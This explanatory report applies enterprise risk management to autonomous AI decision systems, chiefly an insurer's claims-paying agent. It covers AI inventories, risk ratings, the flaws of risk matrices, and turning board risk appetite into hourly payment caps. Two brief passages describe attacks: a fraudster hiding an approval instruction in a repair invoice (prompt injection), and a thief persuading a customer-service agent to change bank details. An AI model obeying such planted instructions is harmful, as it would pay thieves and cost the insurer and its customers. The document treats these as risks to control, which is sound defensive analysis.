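# Governing autonomous decision systems through enterprise risk management

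## Enterprise risk management and autonomous decision systems

Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all of an organisation's risks together, within limits that its board sets. Companies without it usually leave each department to look after its own risks, so the treasurer watches exchange rates, the safety officer watches the warehouse and the IT department watches the servers. That works well enough until two departments depend on the same thing. Suppose a supermarket chain's buyers move all fresh produce to one haulage firm, and its online shop separately hires the same firm for home deliveries. Each manager judges the risk of a drivers' strike acceptable, but nobody has judged the risk of empty shelves and missed deliveries in the same week, because nobody's job covers both.

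The best-known account of ERM comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint venture formed in 1985 by five American accounting and auditing associations. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004) defines ERM as a process that directors, managers and staff carry out, both when setting strategy and in daily work, to identify events that could affect the organisation and to keep risk within the amount it is willing to take. COSO expects ERM to give reasonable assurance that a company will meet its goals for financial reporting and legal compliance, because the company largely controls these. Outside events also affect strategy and operations, so for these COSO expects only that the board will learn in good time how far the company is from its goals.

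Internal control is narrower than ERM, and COSO treats it as a part of ERM. It consists of checks that a company's processes work as intended. For example, someone matches each invoice to an order, and the person who requests a payment cannot also approve it. A company can pass every such check and still take far more risk than its owners would accept, or take a great deal of risk on purpose. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012) describes a defence contractor that staked its survival on developing one new military vehicle. The firm would have closed if the government had placed its order elsewhere. Checking invoices could not have shown whether this was wise. ERM adds the kind of debate that the board held at length before agreeing to the gamble.

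COSO wrote its 2004 framework amid the corporate scandals that also led to the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and divided ERM into eight components. The revision, COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), has five components and twenty principles and puts much more weight on the choice of strategy. In it, COSO also predicts that the benefits will far outweigh the costs, a claim that researchers have tested against companies' results. ISO 31000, which the International Organization for Standardization issued in 2009 and revised in 2018, covers similar topics more briefly and defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. It is guidance only, so organisations cannot be certified against it.

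### The cycle and its vocabulary

These frameworks require similar work, though their diagrams differ. The board sets an appetite for risk. Managers identify what could go wrong, assess how likely and how bad it would be, choose a response, monitor the result and report to the board, which may then change the appetite. In practice the steps overlap and people go back and forth between them.

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk a board is willing to take to achieve its aims. The supermarket's board might accept a good deal of spoiled fruit to keep its shelves full, but almost no chance of selling unsafe meat. Risk tolerance is the measurable variation from an objective, or the size of loss, that the organisation will accept for one activity, such as fresh-food waste of up to 4 per cent of stock in any month. A limit is a number or rule, derived from the tolerance, that nobody may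 exceed. Unlike appetite and tolerance, it is specific enough for a store manager to apply to daily decisions, such as ordering no more than three days' supply of strawberries.

Many companies never write down their risk appetite. Rittenberg and Martens cite a 2011 survey in which fewer than half of respondents had a formal process for developing and communicating one. Experienced staff can often manage without a written statement because they learn from colleagues and past disputes which risks the company will accept. Software does not learn this way, so any limit its designers leave out will not constrain it.

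A risk assessment should estimate both inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls, and residual risk, which is the risk that remains after them. Suppose a store has a 10 per cent chance each year of a power cut long enough to ruin $200,000 of frozen stock. The inherent risk has an expected cost of 0.10 × $200,000 = $20,000 a year. A backup generator that starts nine times in ten lowers the chance of ruin to 1 per cent, so the residual risk has an expected cost of $2,000 a year. The generator costs $8,000 a year and reduces expected losses by $18,000, but the store still loses the full $200,000 if the generator fails during a long power cut. If the board tolerates no single loss above $50,000, the store also needs insurance for the other $150,000.

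The store has now used two of the four responses on COSO's 2004 list by reducing the risk with a generator and sharing it with an insurer. It could also have accepted the risk as it stood, or avoided it by not selling frozen food. Managers then watch key risk indicators, which are regular measurements that should change before losses occur, such as the number of failed generator tests. When an indicator crosses its threshold, they report it to their superiors.

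Companies commonly divide these duties into three lines, a model maintained by the Institute of Internal Auditors, one of COSO's sponsors. In the supermarket, store managers run the freezers and are responsible for the risk, a central risk team sets the rules and challenges the managers' figures, and internal auditors check both the managers and the risk team and report to the board.

### From advice to action

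An autonomous decision system is software whose decisions take effect without a person approving each one. Suppose an insurer uses software to help with claims. Advisory software estimates what a claim is worth, and a claims handler decides what to pay. Supervised software decides on the payment, but a handler must approve it before the money is sent. Autonomous software reads the claim, decides on the payment and instructs the bank, and the handler may learn of the payment from a report the following week. An autonomous system is usually called an agent if a language model plans the steps and operates tools such as the payment system.

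The same model could fill all of these roles. The roles differ mainly in which systems the model can write to and whether any of its actions wait for a person's approval. A single system can also be autonomous for some cases and supervised for others. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), guidance that COSO commissioned, gives the example of an accounting agent that posts a match between two records by itself only when its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. The agent queues everything else for human review.

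The distinction between supervised and autonomous software is less clear than it seems. For controls over financial reporting, Emett and colleagues say that management relies on the AI when management approves a posting after seeing only the AI's output, but not when the responsible employee redoes the match for all items or a sample. The same reasoning suggests that a claims handler who reads the software's summary and approves it provides little actual supervision.

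The risk of an autonomous decision system depends on the stakes of its decisions. In *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Calagna, Cassidy and Park (2021) rate software that suggests the next song as low risk, and software that automates decisions people used to make, such as the terms of an insurance policy, as higher risk.

### Assumptions under strain

Enterprise risk management (ERM) developed around people. When COSO listed ERM's limitations in 2004, it named faulty human judgement, simple mistakes, collusion between two or more people, and managers who override the rules. Software that acts on its own can fail in other ways, and several risk management practices suit it poorly.

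Many companies update their risk register once a year, which is reasonable when a business changes slowly. But a vendor can replace the model inside a claims agent overnight, so Emett and colleagues want the register to change whenever the model, its data or its settings do. In one of their illustrative cases, a legal team used AI to extract termination clauses from contracts, and a vendor's update to the text-recognition software made the results worse. The team reversed the update within 24 hours of noticing, but its monitoring was quarterly, so a similar fault could go unnoticed for as long as three months.

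People also work slowly enough to give managers time to catch errors, though managers seldom think of this time as a control. A clerk who settles a case every ten minutes completes 48 in an eight-hour day, so a supervisor who checks the work that evening can still catch a misunderstanding before it affects many cases. Software that settles one case a second completes 28,800 in the same period. An evening check would then prevent little, so controls must either act before decisions take effect or stop the software within minutes.

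Errors made by clerks are largely independent. Different clerks tend to make different mistakes on different days, so the total stays fairly steady. Suppose a department makes 10,000 decisions a month, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is 100. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, and a month with more than 130 errors would be very unusual. Now suppose that an autonomous system makes all 10,000 decisions, and that a single fault, with a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any month, makes them all wrong. This is a common-cause failure. The expected number of errors is still 100, but the standard deviation is about 995, and a month with the fault has 10,000 errors. An auditor who samples the decisions will find no errors in about 99 months out of 100, and those samples will reveal nothing about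 the month in which the fault occurs.

Risk managers know about correlated losses. Rittenberg and Martens argue that banks with a clear appetite for mortgage-backed investments would probably have asked, before the financial crisis, what would happen if mortgages failed together. That requires thousands of households to get into trouble, whereas one wrong setting in software can cause many errors at once. In another example from Emett and colleagues, a misconfigured currency conversion caused an accounting system to flag many matches as exceptions, which delayed the month-end close by two days. Fortunately, these errors went to people for review. A setting that was wrong in the other direction might have let false matches through unseen.

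Finally, ERM assumes that a named person is responsible for each decision. When a claims handler overpays, the manager knows whom to ask and can retrain or discipline that person. For decisions made by AI tools, Emett and colleagues propose that each tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for its outcomes. This seems a sound start, but it changes what accountability means, because the owner answers for thousands of decisions she never saw. That is fair only if she had a say in the tool's limits. Companies were slow to take even this step. Calagna and colleagues report that in a 2020 Deloitte survey, about 26 per cent of companies using AI had a single executive responsible for its risks.

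### How the frameworks reached AI

Standard-setters have mostly adapted existing standards to AI. In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which divides the work into four functions, namely govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 23894, also published in 2023, applies the ISO 31000 risk management process to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, sets requirements for the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to manage AI, and outside auditors can certify compliance. Bank supervisors have their own rules on models and AI.

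COSO has addressed AI twice, from different starting points. In one case, Calagna and colleagues applied the 2017 ERM framework to AI component by component. Their list of risk responses includes "pursue", which was not on the 2004 list. It means that a company deliberately takes more risk to improve performance, for instance by allowing a model to do more. Their version of "avoid" includes narrowing a model's scope as well as abandoning the model. A company can therefore respond to risk by changing how much an autonomous system is allowed to do.

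The guidance by Emett and colleagues came out on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. It applies the five components and 17 principles of COSO's *Internal Control* (2013) rather than COSO's ERM framework. None of those 17 principles concerns setting a risk appetite or adding up risks across the company, whereas the 2017 ERM framework has a principle for each. Emett and colleagues do ask companies to align their metrics with risk appetite, but this assumes that the board already has one.

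One framework sorts the uses of generative AI into eight capability types, based on what the software does, because product names change too fast to build controls around.

| Capability type | Example |
|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Pulling details out of customer emails |
| Data transformation and integration | Applying standard product categories across online shops |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Processing insurance claims, or matching invoices to orders |
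| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Gathering ledger data, running reconciliations, assigning follow-up tasks and escalating exceptions |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Predicting customer demand |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Scanning sensor data for signs of equipment failure |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Condensing a new privacy regulation for a compliance officer |
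| Human–AI collaboration | Drafting code that a programmer then reviews |

The insurer's agent belongs under transaction processing, and also under orchestration if it plans its own steps. The advice on transaction processing is concrete. Different people should configure the software and review its work, changes to its settings should need several approvals, and staff should periodically redo a reconciliation by hand. The company should also track how often people reverse or override the software's actions. The advice on orchestration, the category for agents, is less detailed. The risks it covers mostly concern how work passes between people, and its worked example, an audit file that reached a junior employee by mistake, is a smaller problem than those raised by an agent that can spend the company's money.

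Emett and colleagues also set out a six-step roadmap, and follow a tool that reads supplier invoices through several of the steps:

1. Set up a governance structure, including a committee from legal, compliance, IT, risk and operations that approves high-impact uses.
2. List every use of generative AI, including "shadow AI" that staff adopted outside official channels, and record each one's owner, purpose, data, model and importance.
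3. Assess the risks of each use. For the invoice reader these include personal data, the frequency of the vendor's updates and changes in invoice layout.
4. Design controls for the significant risks and decide how to measure whether they work. The invoice reader gets confidence thresholds, human review of new layouts and monthly accuracy sampling.
5. Put the controls into operation, train the people who use them and publish the routes for escalating a problem.
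6. Monitor the results against thresholds, adapt the controls and return to the first step.

The roadmap covers the ERM steps of identifying, assessing, responding to and monitoring risk in useful detail, but it has no step in which the board decides how much loss it will bear. This gap is clearest in Emett and colleagues' predictions about generative AI. Because its answers vary, they expect companies to judge it less by pass or fail and more by ranges of acceptable performance, with separate ranges for accuracy, data leakage, bias and other qualities. Those ranges are risk tolerances, and if they are not based on the board's risk appetite, the managers who set them are guessing how much risk the board would accept.

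To bring the claims agent under ERM, the insurer therefore needs a series of controls, each of which depends on the one before. Someone has to find the agent, along with any others that departments have quietly set up, and rate the harm that its errors could do. Someone has to turn the board's risk appetite into limits that software can apply, and managers have to decide which cases must go to a person. An automatic check has to compare each proposed payment with the limits before it is paid. People need the power to approve, override and shut down the agent, and enough time and information to use that power well. Someone also has to keep measuring what the agent does and report problems to the board while there is still time to change the limits.

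## Finding the systems in use and rating their risks

An AI inventory is a register of the AI systems that an organisation uses or is building. Its entry for the claims agent needs enough detail for someone outside the claims department to judge what the agent could get wrong. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's banks and insurers, published draft guidelines on what to record in November 2025 and the final version on 7 October 2026. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* summarises the draft's list, which runs from a system's purpose and data to its validation status. Under the final version, the inventory should also show the approved modes of use, the training data and the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. An entry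 for the claims agent might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | Decides what to pay on a claim and instructs the bank |
| Model | An outside vendor's language model, with the version now in use |
| Data | Claim forms, photographs, repair invoices, policy records |
| Dependencies | Payment system, customer database, the vendor's service |
| Approved modes of use | Pays alone within its limits, and prepares other cases for a handler |
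| Stage and validation | In use, with the date and result of the last independent test |
| Materiality rating | High, with the reasons |
| People responsible | Head of claims as owner, and the engineer who may change the settings |

For an agent, it helps to also record which accounts and tools it can use and who can switch it off. Two agents with the same model and purpose can differ greatly in what they can change.

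The insurer needs a register entry for each use of a model, because the same language model might be used to pay claims in one department and correct spelling in another. The law firm Hogan Lovells likewise describes the MAS assessment as covering each instance of AI use. Each entry should also name the underlying model, so that the insurer can find every affected use if the vendor changes or withdraws it.

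The head of claims is the natural owner of the claims agent because they benefit from faster payments and can decide to stop using it. An IT manager could keep the software running but has no say in which claims the insurer pays. MAS's draft also called for a designated control function to help identify AI across the firm. That division of labour makes sense because the owner keeps one entry accurate while a central team looks for missing entries.

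### Systems that nobody declared

Most companies start by asking each department what AI it uses. The answers are incomplete, partly because staff fear losing a tool they like and partly because they don't think of a feature in their ordinary software as AI. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed Rules Show MAS Is Ready to End Unchecked AI Growth* lists embedded features, cloud tools and even small decision engines as items to include in an AI inventory.

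Other records can fill some of the gaps. Expense claims show subscriptions, and network logs show traffic to companies that sell access to models. The quickest way to find agents, though, is probably to start with what the company most wants to protect. For example, the payment system's administrators can list every account able to send money and find out whether a person or a program operates each one. An agent using an employee's login will look like a person on that list, but an account that approves hundreds of items an hour at three in the morning should be investigated.

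Features that vendors add later are harder to find. Suppose the insurer bought its claims software five years ago, and last month's routine update added an assistant that settles simple claims. The purchasing department reviewed the product before the assistant existed. The insurer can ask its vendors which features use AI and whether it can switch them off, and its contracts can require vendors to give notice of new ones. It has good reason to take these steps, at least in Singapore, where MAS holds institutions accountable for AI that third parties built or run. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS expects an institution to consider limiting, suspending or replacing such a service if it cannot bring the risk within its appetite.

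A company can roughly estimate how many systems it has missed by comparing the results of two searches, the same method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose a survey finds 40 systems and the network logs show 30, with 20 on both lists, so the company knows of 50. The logs include half of the systems the survey found. If the two searches are independent, the logs probably include about half of all systems, which makes the total about 60 and leaves about ten undiscovered. The true total is likely to be higher, because staff who conceal a tool from the survey may also run it on a personal phone, where the company's logs won't record it.

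### Tracing what an agent can do

Once the agent is on the list, someone has to work out what could go wrong with it. Tracing what the agent can read, what it decides and what it can change is more productive than starting a workshop from a blank page, which tends to produce general worries such as bias or hallucination (a model confidently making up facts).

The claims agent reads claim forms, photographs, invoices and emails. Strangers write most of this material, and language models do not reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from other text. A fraudster could use a repair invoice to hide an instruction to approve the claim, an attack known as prompt injection.

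The agent then decides whether the policy covers the loss, how much to pay and whether the documents look genuine. It may also decide whether a case is ordinary enough to settle without a person. That last decision is easy to forget, and if the agent gets it wrong, the case never reaches a handler who might have caught its other errors.

To determine what the agent can change, the assessor should check its account's permissions, not the project description. The agent is supposed to send payments and update the status of claims, but if the developers gave it an existing account, it may also be able to edit customers' bank details.

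The serious risks come from combinations of what an agent can read and what it can do. A thief could steal money through an agent that reads strangers' invoices, edits bank details and sends payments. An agent that reads medical reports and writes letters could leak private information outside the company. If an agent reads six sources and operates five tools, there are 30 pairs of source and tool to consider, most of which pose little risk. For each of the others, the assessor asks how many cases a fault would affect before anyone noticed and whether the company could undo the damage. A claim's status can be corrected quickly, but money sent to a thief usually can't be recovered.

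The difference between an agent's inherent risk (without controls) and its residual risk (with them) measures how much the company relies on those controls. If an agent is dangerous without one particular check and harmless with it, testers should spend most of their time on that check. Assessors are often tempted to skip inherent risk, since nobody intends to run the agent without its controls, but they then can't measure that reliance.

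### Two official schemes

The US scheme began with statistical models, such as those that predict which borrowers will default. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known by the Federal Reserve's reference number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

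Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can sometimes measure by the size of the loan portfolio concerned. Purpose is a matter of judgement, but a model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally ranks above one that does neither. If a bank uses the same forecasting technique to predict queues in its branches and losses on its mortgages, only the mortgage model is likely to be material. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than record it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

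The agencies then consider materiality together with inherent risk. That term is easy to misread, because in ERM it means the risk before controls, while in SR 26-2 it means risk that comes from the model's construction, including its assumptions, its complexity and the quality of its data. The agencies also warn that a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if people misuse it.

SR 26-2 is less strict than its predecessor, SR 11-7. The agencies previously wrote that banks should maintain a model inventory, but now describe one as common industry practice. They expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also say the guidance is not enforceable and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply, although supervisors may still act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

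The most important part of SR 26-2 for autonomous systems is a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank used a conventional model to score loan applicants and an agent to read the scores and grant the loans, the guidance would cover only the model, even though the agent makes the loans. The agencies add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover, which is reasonable but gives the bank little help in choosing them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future", but it gives no date, and the request would only gather comments.

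MAS went the other way. Its guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation. In the draft, MAS proposed to rate each use on three dimensions, which Hogan Lovells defines:

- Impact is the potential harm to the institution, its customers and others if the system fails.
- Complexity depends on the technology, how the institution applies it and the data it uses.
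- Reliance reflects how much autonomy the system has and how closely people oversee the process.

The Straits Times reports that the final guidelines call for risk assessments that consider factors including the possible consequences of poor performance and the extent of the system's autonomy. These two correspond to impact and reliance in the draft. Adding autonomy is useful when rating an agent because it separates the advisory and autonomous versions of the insurer's software, which could look almost identical on exposure and purpose in the American sense.

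MAS also does not require institutions to assess every use at length. Basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, are enough for uses that are unlikely to do material harm if they perform poorly, such as proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need closer scrutiny and stronger controls.

The guidelines take effect in two stages. From 7 October 2027, institutions must have their oversight, inventories and risk assessments in place. By 7 October 2028, they must also meet the expectations on staff, technology and life-cycle controls such as testing, monitoring and human oversight. (The Straits Times gives the second date as 8 October.) The draft had proposed a single 12-month transition period. Between the two dates, an insurer could meet MAS's timetable while using an agent that it has rated high risk but not yet tested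 to the standard MAS will expect. A sensible board would have the agent tested without waiting for the second deadline. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance, so institutions may have to revise their ratings soon after completing them.

For more practical guidance, firms can use a handbook that a consortium of 24 financial firms developed with MAS and published in March 2026. One section covers identifying AI, rating its materiality and building inventories, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management Published for Singapore*.

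### Turning judgements into scores

When an insurer rates its systems on several dimensions, the way it combines the scores can change a system's overall rating. Suppose it scores impact, complexity and reliance from 1 to 5. A very simple payment system with no human oversight might score 5 for impact, 1 for complexity and 5 for reliance. The average of 3.7 would make the risk look moderate, even though simplicity does little to protect a company from a system that can pay out large sums unwatched. If the insurer used the highest score instead, the system would get a 5, but the insurer would probably have more systems in the top grade than it could examine.

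*AURA* (2025), whose name stands for Agent Autonomy Risk Assessment, proposes a score for agents, called gamma. In simplified form it is a weighted sum:

γ = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score on one dimension of risk in one context, and wᵢ is the weight the company gives it. The method includes ways to involve a person and suggest mitigations, and an agent can also run the assessment on itself. A sum, like an average, can hide a severe risk on one dimension. With five equally weighted dimensions, an action with the maximum score on one and zero on the rest gets a fifth of the maximum total, even if that one dimension is theft. Self-assessment is also unreliable when a model misunderstands an action, because it is likely to misjudge the risk as well. *AURA* remains a proposal, without evidence that agents with higher scores go on to cause larger losses.

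Multiplication suits this problem better. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) sets out a Bayesian framework, meaning one built on conditional probabilities, that breaks expected loss into three factors:

E[L] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation A. E[S | H] is the average severity of harm when it occurs. P(H | F, A) depends on what happens between the failure and its consequences, so it can change even if the model stays the same.

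Suppose a supermarket's software for ordering fresh food has a 2 per cent chance each month of a fault that would waste $300,000 of stock. While buyers approve the orders, they catch nine faults in ten, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × $300,000 = $600 a month. The supermarket then lets the software place orders itself, with automatic checks that catch one fault in five. The expected loss rises to 0.02 × 0.8 × $300,000 = $4,800 a month. A test of the software's accuracy would not show this increase, because the software is no less accurate.

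The framework's main illustration is Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that lost about $440 million on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new trading code on only seven of eight servers, and the eighth sent out large numbers of unintended orders for about 45 minutes. The formula fits this accident well, but explaining one past accident does not show that it would rank other systems correctly. The paper supplies proofs and describes the research that a proper test would require, but it does not carry out that test, so the framework is best treated as a clear way to organise an estimate.

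The middle factor, the share of faults that get past the buyers, is also hard to measure. The supermarket could plant harmless test faults and count how many its buyers miss. If they miss two out of 20, the best estimate is 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 per cent. The expected loss under supervision could then range from about $70 to $1,900 a month, even before accounting for uncertainty in the other two factors.

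### The trouble with the matrix

Instead of either formula, most companies use a simpler grid, with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other, and cells coloured green, amber and red. Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that they can rank risks in the wrong order.

The smallest possible risk matrix splits likelihood and severity once each, for example at 50 per cent and $0.5 million. A risk above both thresholds rates high, one above only one threshold rates medium, and one below both rates low.

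| Risk | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 51% chance of losing $0.51m | $0.26m | High |
| 49% chance of losing $1m | $0.49m | Medium |
| 49% chance of losing $0.49m | $0.24m | Low |

The medium risk has almost twice the expected loss of the high one. The high and low risks are two grades apart, but their expected losses differ by only $20,000.

Cox showed that risk matrices commonly rate smaller expected losses above larger ones when likelihood and severity move in opposite directions, as they often do in business, where small losses are frequent and large ones rare. Suppose that for every risk a company faces, the likelihood and the severity in millions of dollars add up to 0.75. A 65 per cent chance of losing $0.1 million rates medium and has an expected loss of $65,000. A 37.5 per cent chance of losing $0.375 million rates low and has an expected loss of about $141,000. In this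 example, every medium risk has a lower expected loss than every low one. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because a manager who fixed the medium risks first would do worse than one who picked at random.

He also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Many of the other pairs fall in the same cell even though the two risks differ greatly in size. If the top severity band is open-ended, a fault in an autonomous system that costs $2 million would get the same severity rating as one that could bankrupt the company.

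Defenders of the matrix reply that Cox's examples assume knowledge that companies don't have. If nobody can tell a 49 per cent chance from a 51 per cent chance, an error at the boundary hardly matters. They also say a company can use the matrix to start a discussion and sort a long list without using it to rank individual risks or allocate a budget. Nijs Jan Duijm, in *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015), accepts many of the weaknesses and looks for ways to reduce them through better design.

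A common improvement is to make each band ten times as large as the one below it. This handles rare disasters much better, but it can still rank a smaller risk above a larger one. In a cell for likelihoods of 1 to 10 per cent and losses of $100,000 to $1 million, expected losses range from $1,000 to $100,000. The cell above it covers the same losses at likelihoods of 10 to 100 per cent, so its expected losses start at $10,000. A risk in the higher cell can therefore have about a tenth of the expected loss of a risk in the lower one, an error too large to dismiss as a borderline case like 49 versus 51 per cent.

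The defence holds up for a first sort. An insurer with 60 systems can use a matrix to pick the ten that need closer review, provided it puts anything near a boundary in the higher grade. For those ten, it should write down numerical estimates of likelihood and loss, with ranges, because it must next decide how much to spend on controls and how tightly to limit each system, and a colour is not enough to decide either.

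Ranking by expected loss alone also has a flaw, because a board may care much more about one loss of $10 million than about a hundred losses of $100,000. But that concern does not justify the small matrix above, which gave the larger possible loss the lower grade.

### What a rating misses

A rating describes a system as it was on the day of the assessment, and agents are easy to change. The simplest change is to add a tool, which an engineer can do in an afternoon without touching the model. If an agent reads six sources, a sixth tool adds six new pairs of source and tool, one of which may complete a new route. The agencies behind SR 26-2 advise extra analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use, and the same rule would work well for tools and permissions. Like the risk register, the rating should change whenever the system does, although some changes will become visible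 only through monitoring after deployment.

Model updates are harder to notice because everything in the inventory except the version number can stay the same. A company can keep a set of old cases, run each new version on them before it goes live and look at every decision that differs. If a new version decides all 300 cases in a test set as the old one did, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the new version would change no more than about 1 per cent of similar decisions. This result is reassuring about common cases, but the test could easily miss a changed decision in a rare, expensive one.

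The largest gap in these assessments is the risk that arises from interactions between systems. Suppose the insurer also has a customer-service agent that can update bank details after a chat with a policyholder. Its assessors give it a modest rating because it cannot send money, and they are reassured that the claims agent pays only to the bank details on file. A thief who persuades the customer-service agent to change those details will be paid by the claims agent, but neither system's assessment includes this theft. With 40 systems there are 780 pairs, far too many to study one by one, so it is more practical to list and examine the records that one system can write and another relies on.

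Systems can also fail together without exchanging any data. The US agencies ask banks to assess model risk in aggregate, including reliance on common data, assumptions and methods. The inventory's dependencies field is essential for this. Suppose 20 systems are each rated low because none could lose more than $100,000, but all 20 use the same vendor's model. A bad update to that model could cost the company $2 million at once. If the board tolerates no single loss above $1 million, this would breach its tolerance, and the individual ratings would not show it even though each is correct.

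## Turning risk appetite into limits on a system

A high materiality rating means an insurer should control its claims agent tightly, but it doesn't set how much the agent may pay out in an hour. That limit should come from the board, and boards mostly express risk appetite in words rather than numbers. Suppose the insurer's directors declare that they will accept small, scattered errors in return for paying honest claims quickly, but that no single fault may do noticeable damage to a year's profit. Software cannot apply that statement because it specifies no amount or period.

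The finance director therefore converts the appetite into a tolerance by asking how large a loss the directors would notice. If the insurer earns $25 million a year, they might choose 1 per cent of that, which makes the tolerance for claims payments $250,000 per event. The head of claims and the engineers then derive limits from the tolerance: a maximum for each payment, a maximum total per hour, a list of tools the agent may use and a list of irreversible acts it may not perform alone. A computer can test a proposed action against each limit and return a yes or a no.

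Starting with a limit instead of the risk appetite can cause problems, as the claims agent shows. An engineer picks a figure that sounds prudent, such as $2,000 per claim, and the board approves it because it looks small.

### The claims agent in numbers

The agent settles 200,000 claims a year, or 800 on each of 250 working days. The mean payment is $300, so it pays out $60 million a year. It pays 0.5 per cent of claims wrongly, which is 1,000 a year, or about four each working day. The expected loss from these ordinary errors is 1,000 × $300 = $300,000 a year. The directors said they would accept scattered errors of this kind. The agent may pay no more than $2,000 on any one claim.

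Now suppose an update breaks the step that checks whether a claim is genuine while a gang is submitting false claims by script. The agent pays 1,000 false claims an hour, each at the $2,000 cap, and staff take four hours to notice and stop it. The insurer loses 4 × 1,000 × $2,000 = $8 million, 32 times its tolerance, although every payment was within the limit. A cap on single payments does little against a common-cause failure like this because it doesn't limit the number of payments.

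If the staff had noticed after one hour, the loss would have been $2 million. Suppose the risk team estimates that a one-hour failure happens in 2 per cent of years and a four-hour failure in 1 per cent. To keep the figures round, it ignores ordinary errors in those years. The insurer then loses $0.3 million in 97 per cent of years, $2 million in 2 per cent and $8 million in 1 per cent.

### Measuring the loss

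Expected loss is the average over all the possibilities, each weighted by its probability:

E[L] = 0.97 × $0.3m + 0.02 × $2m + 0.01 × $8m = $0.411m

Value at risk at a level α is the smallest amount that the loss will stay at or below with a probability of at least α:

VaR_α(L) = min{x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ α}

In this example the loss is $0.3 million or less in exactly 97 per cent of years, so the 97 per cent value at risk is $0.3 million.

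Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst given share of cases. At 97 per cent, that means the worst 3 per cent of years:

ES₉₇(L) = (0.02 × $2m + 0.01 × $8m) / 0.03 = $4m

The same agent has a yearly risk of $0.411 million, $0.3 million or $4 million, depending on which measure the risk team reports to the board.

Expected loss is the right figure for deciding whether a control is worth its cost over many years, but it doesn't show how uneven the losses are. No single year would cost the expected $411,000. A board that saw only this number might think the agent slightly worse than its ordinary errors suggest and overlook the main danger, which is a year that costs about a third of the profit.

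Value at risk does not reflect the size of losses beyond its threshold. If the worst failure cost $80 million instead of $8 million, the 97 per cent value at risk would still be $0.3 million. It can also jump when probabilities barely change. If ordinary years made up 96.9 per cent of the total instead of 97, it would rise from $0.3 million to $2 million. Nor can values at risk be safely added across systems, which matters a great deal for enterprise risk management. Suppose two departments each run a system with a 2 per cent chance of losing $5 million, and the failures are independent. Each department could truthfully report a 97 per cent value at risk of zero, but the chance that at least one system fails is 3.96 per cent, so the value at risk for the company as a whole is $5 million.

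Expected shortfall avoids these problems, since the figure for the whole company never exceeds the sum of its parts. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, chose it to replace value at risk in its rules on trading losses. But it is still an average, and here the worst year costs twice as much. It also depends heavily on the probabilities of rare events, which here are guesses. If the four-hour failure happened in 2 per cent of years instead of 1, the expected shortfall would be $6 million instead of $4 million, and no insurer has used claims agents for long enough to know which rate is right. The estimate is good enough to show that the agent's rare losses are far too large for this board, but too imprecise to establish whether they are 16 or 24 times too large.

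### A cap on the hour

The hourly limit depends only on the tolerance and the time it takes to stop the agent, not on those guesses. If stopping it takes four hours, the agent may pay at most $250,000 / 4 = $62,500 an hour. The insurer sets the cap at $50,000 an hour, which limits the loss from a four-hour failure to $200,000 and leaves some room for a slow reaction.

The cap also has to let legitimate claims through. During an eight-hour day, the agent settles about 100 claims and pays about $30,000 each hour. If single payments have a standard deviation of $400 and claims arrive at random, the hourly total has a standard deviation of √(100 × (300² + 400²)) = $5,000. The $50,000 cap is four standard deviations above the mean, so it should seldom delay anyone on an ordinary day. Limiting the number of claims would work much worse, because to guarantee the same maximum at $2,000 each, the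 insurer could allow only 25 claims an hour, a quarter of its normal traffic.

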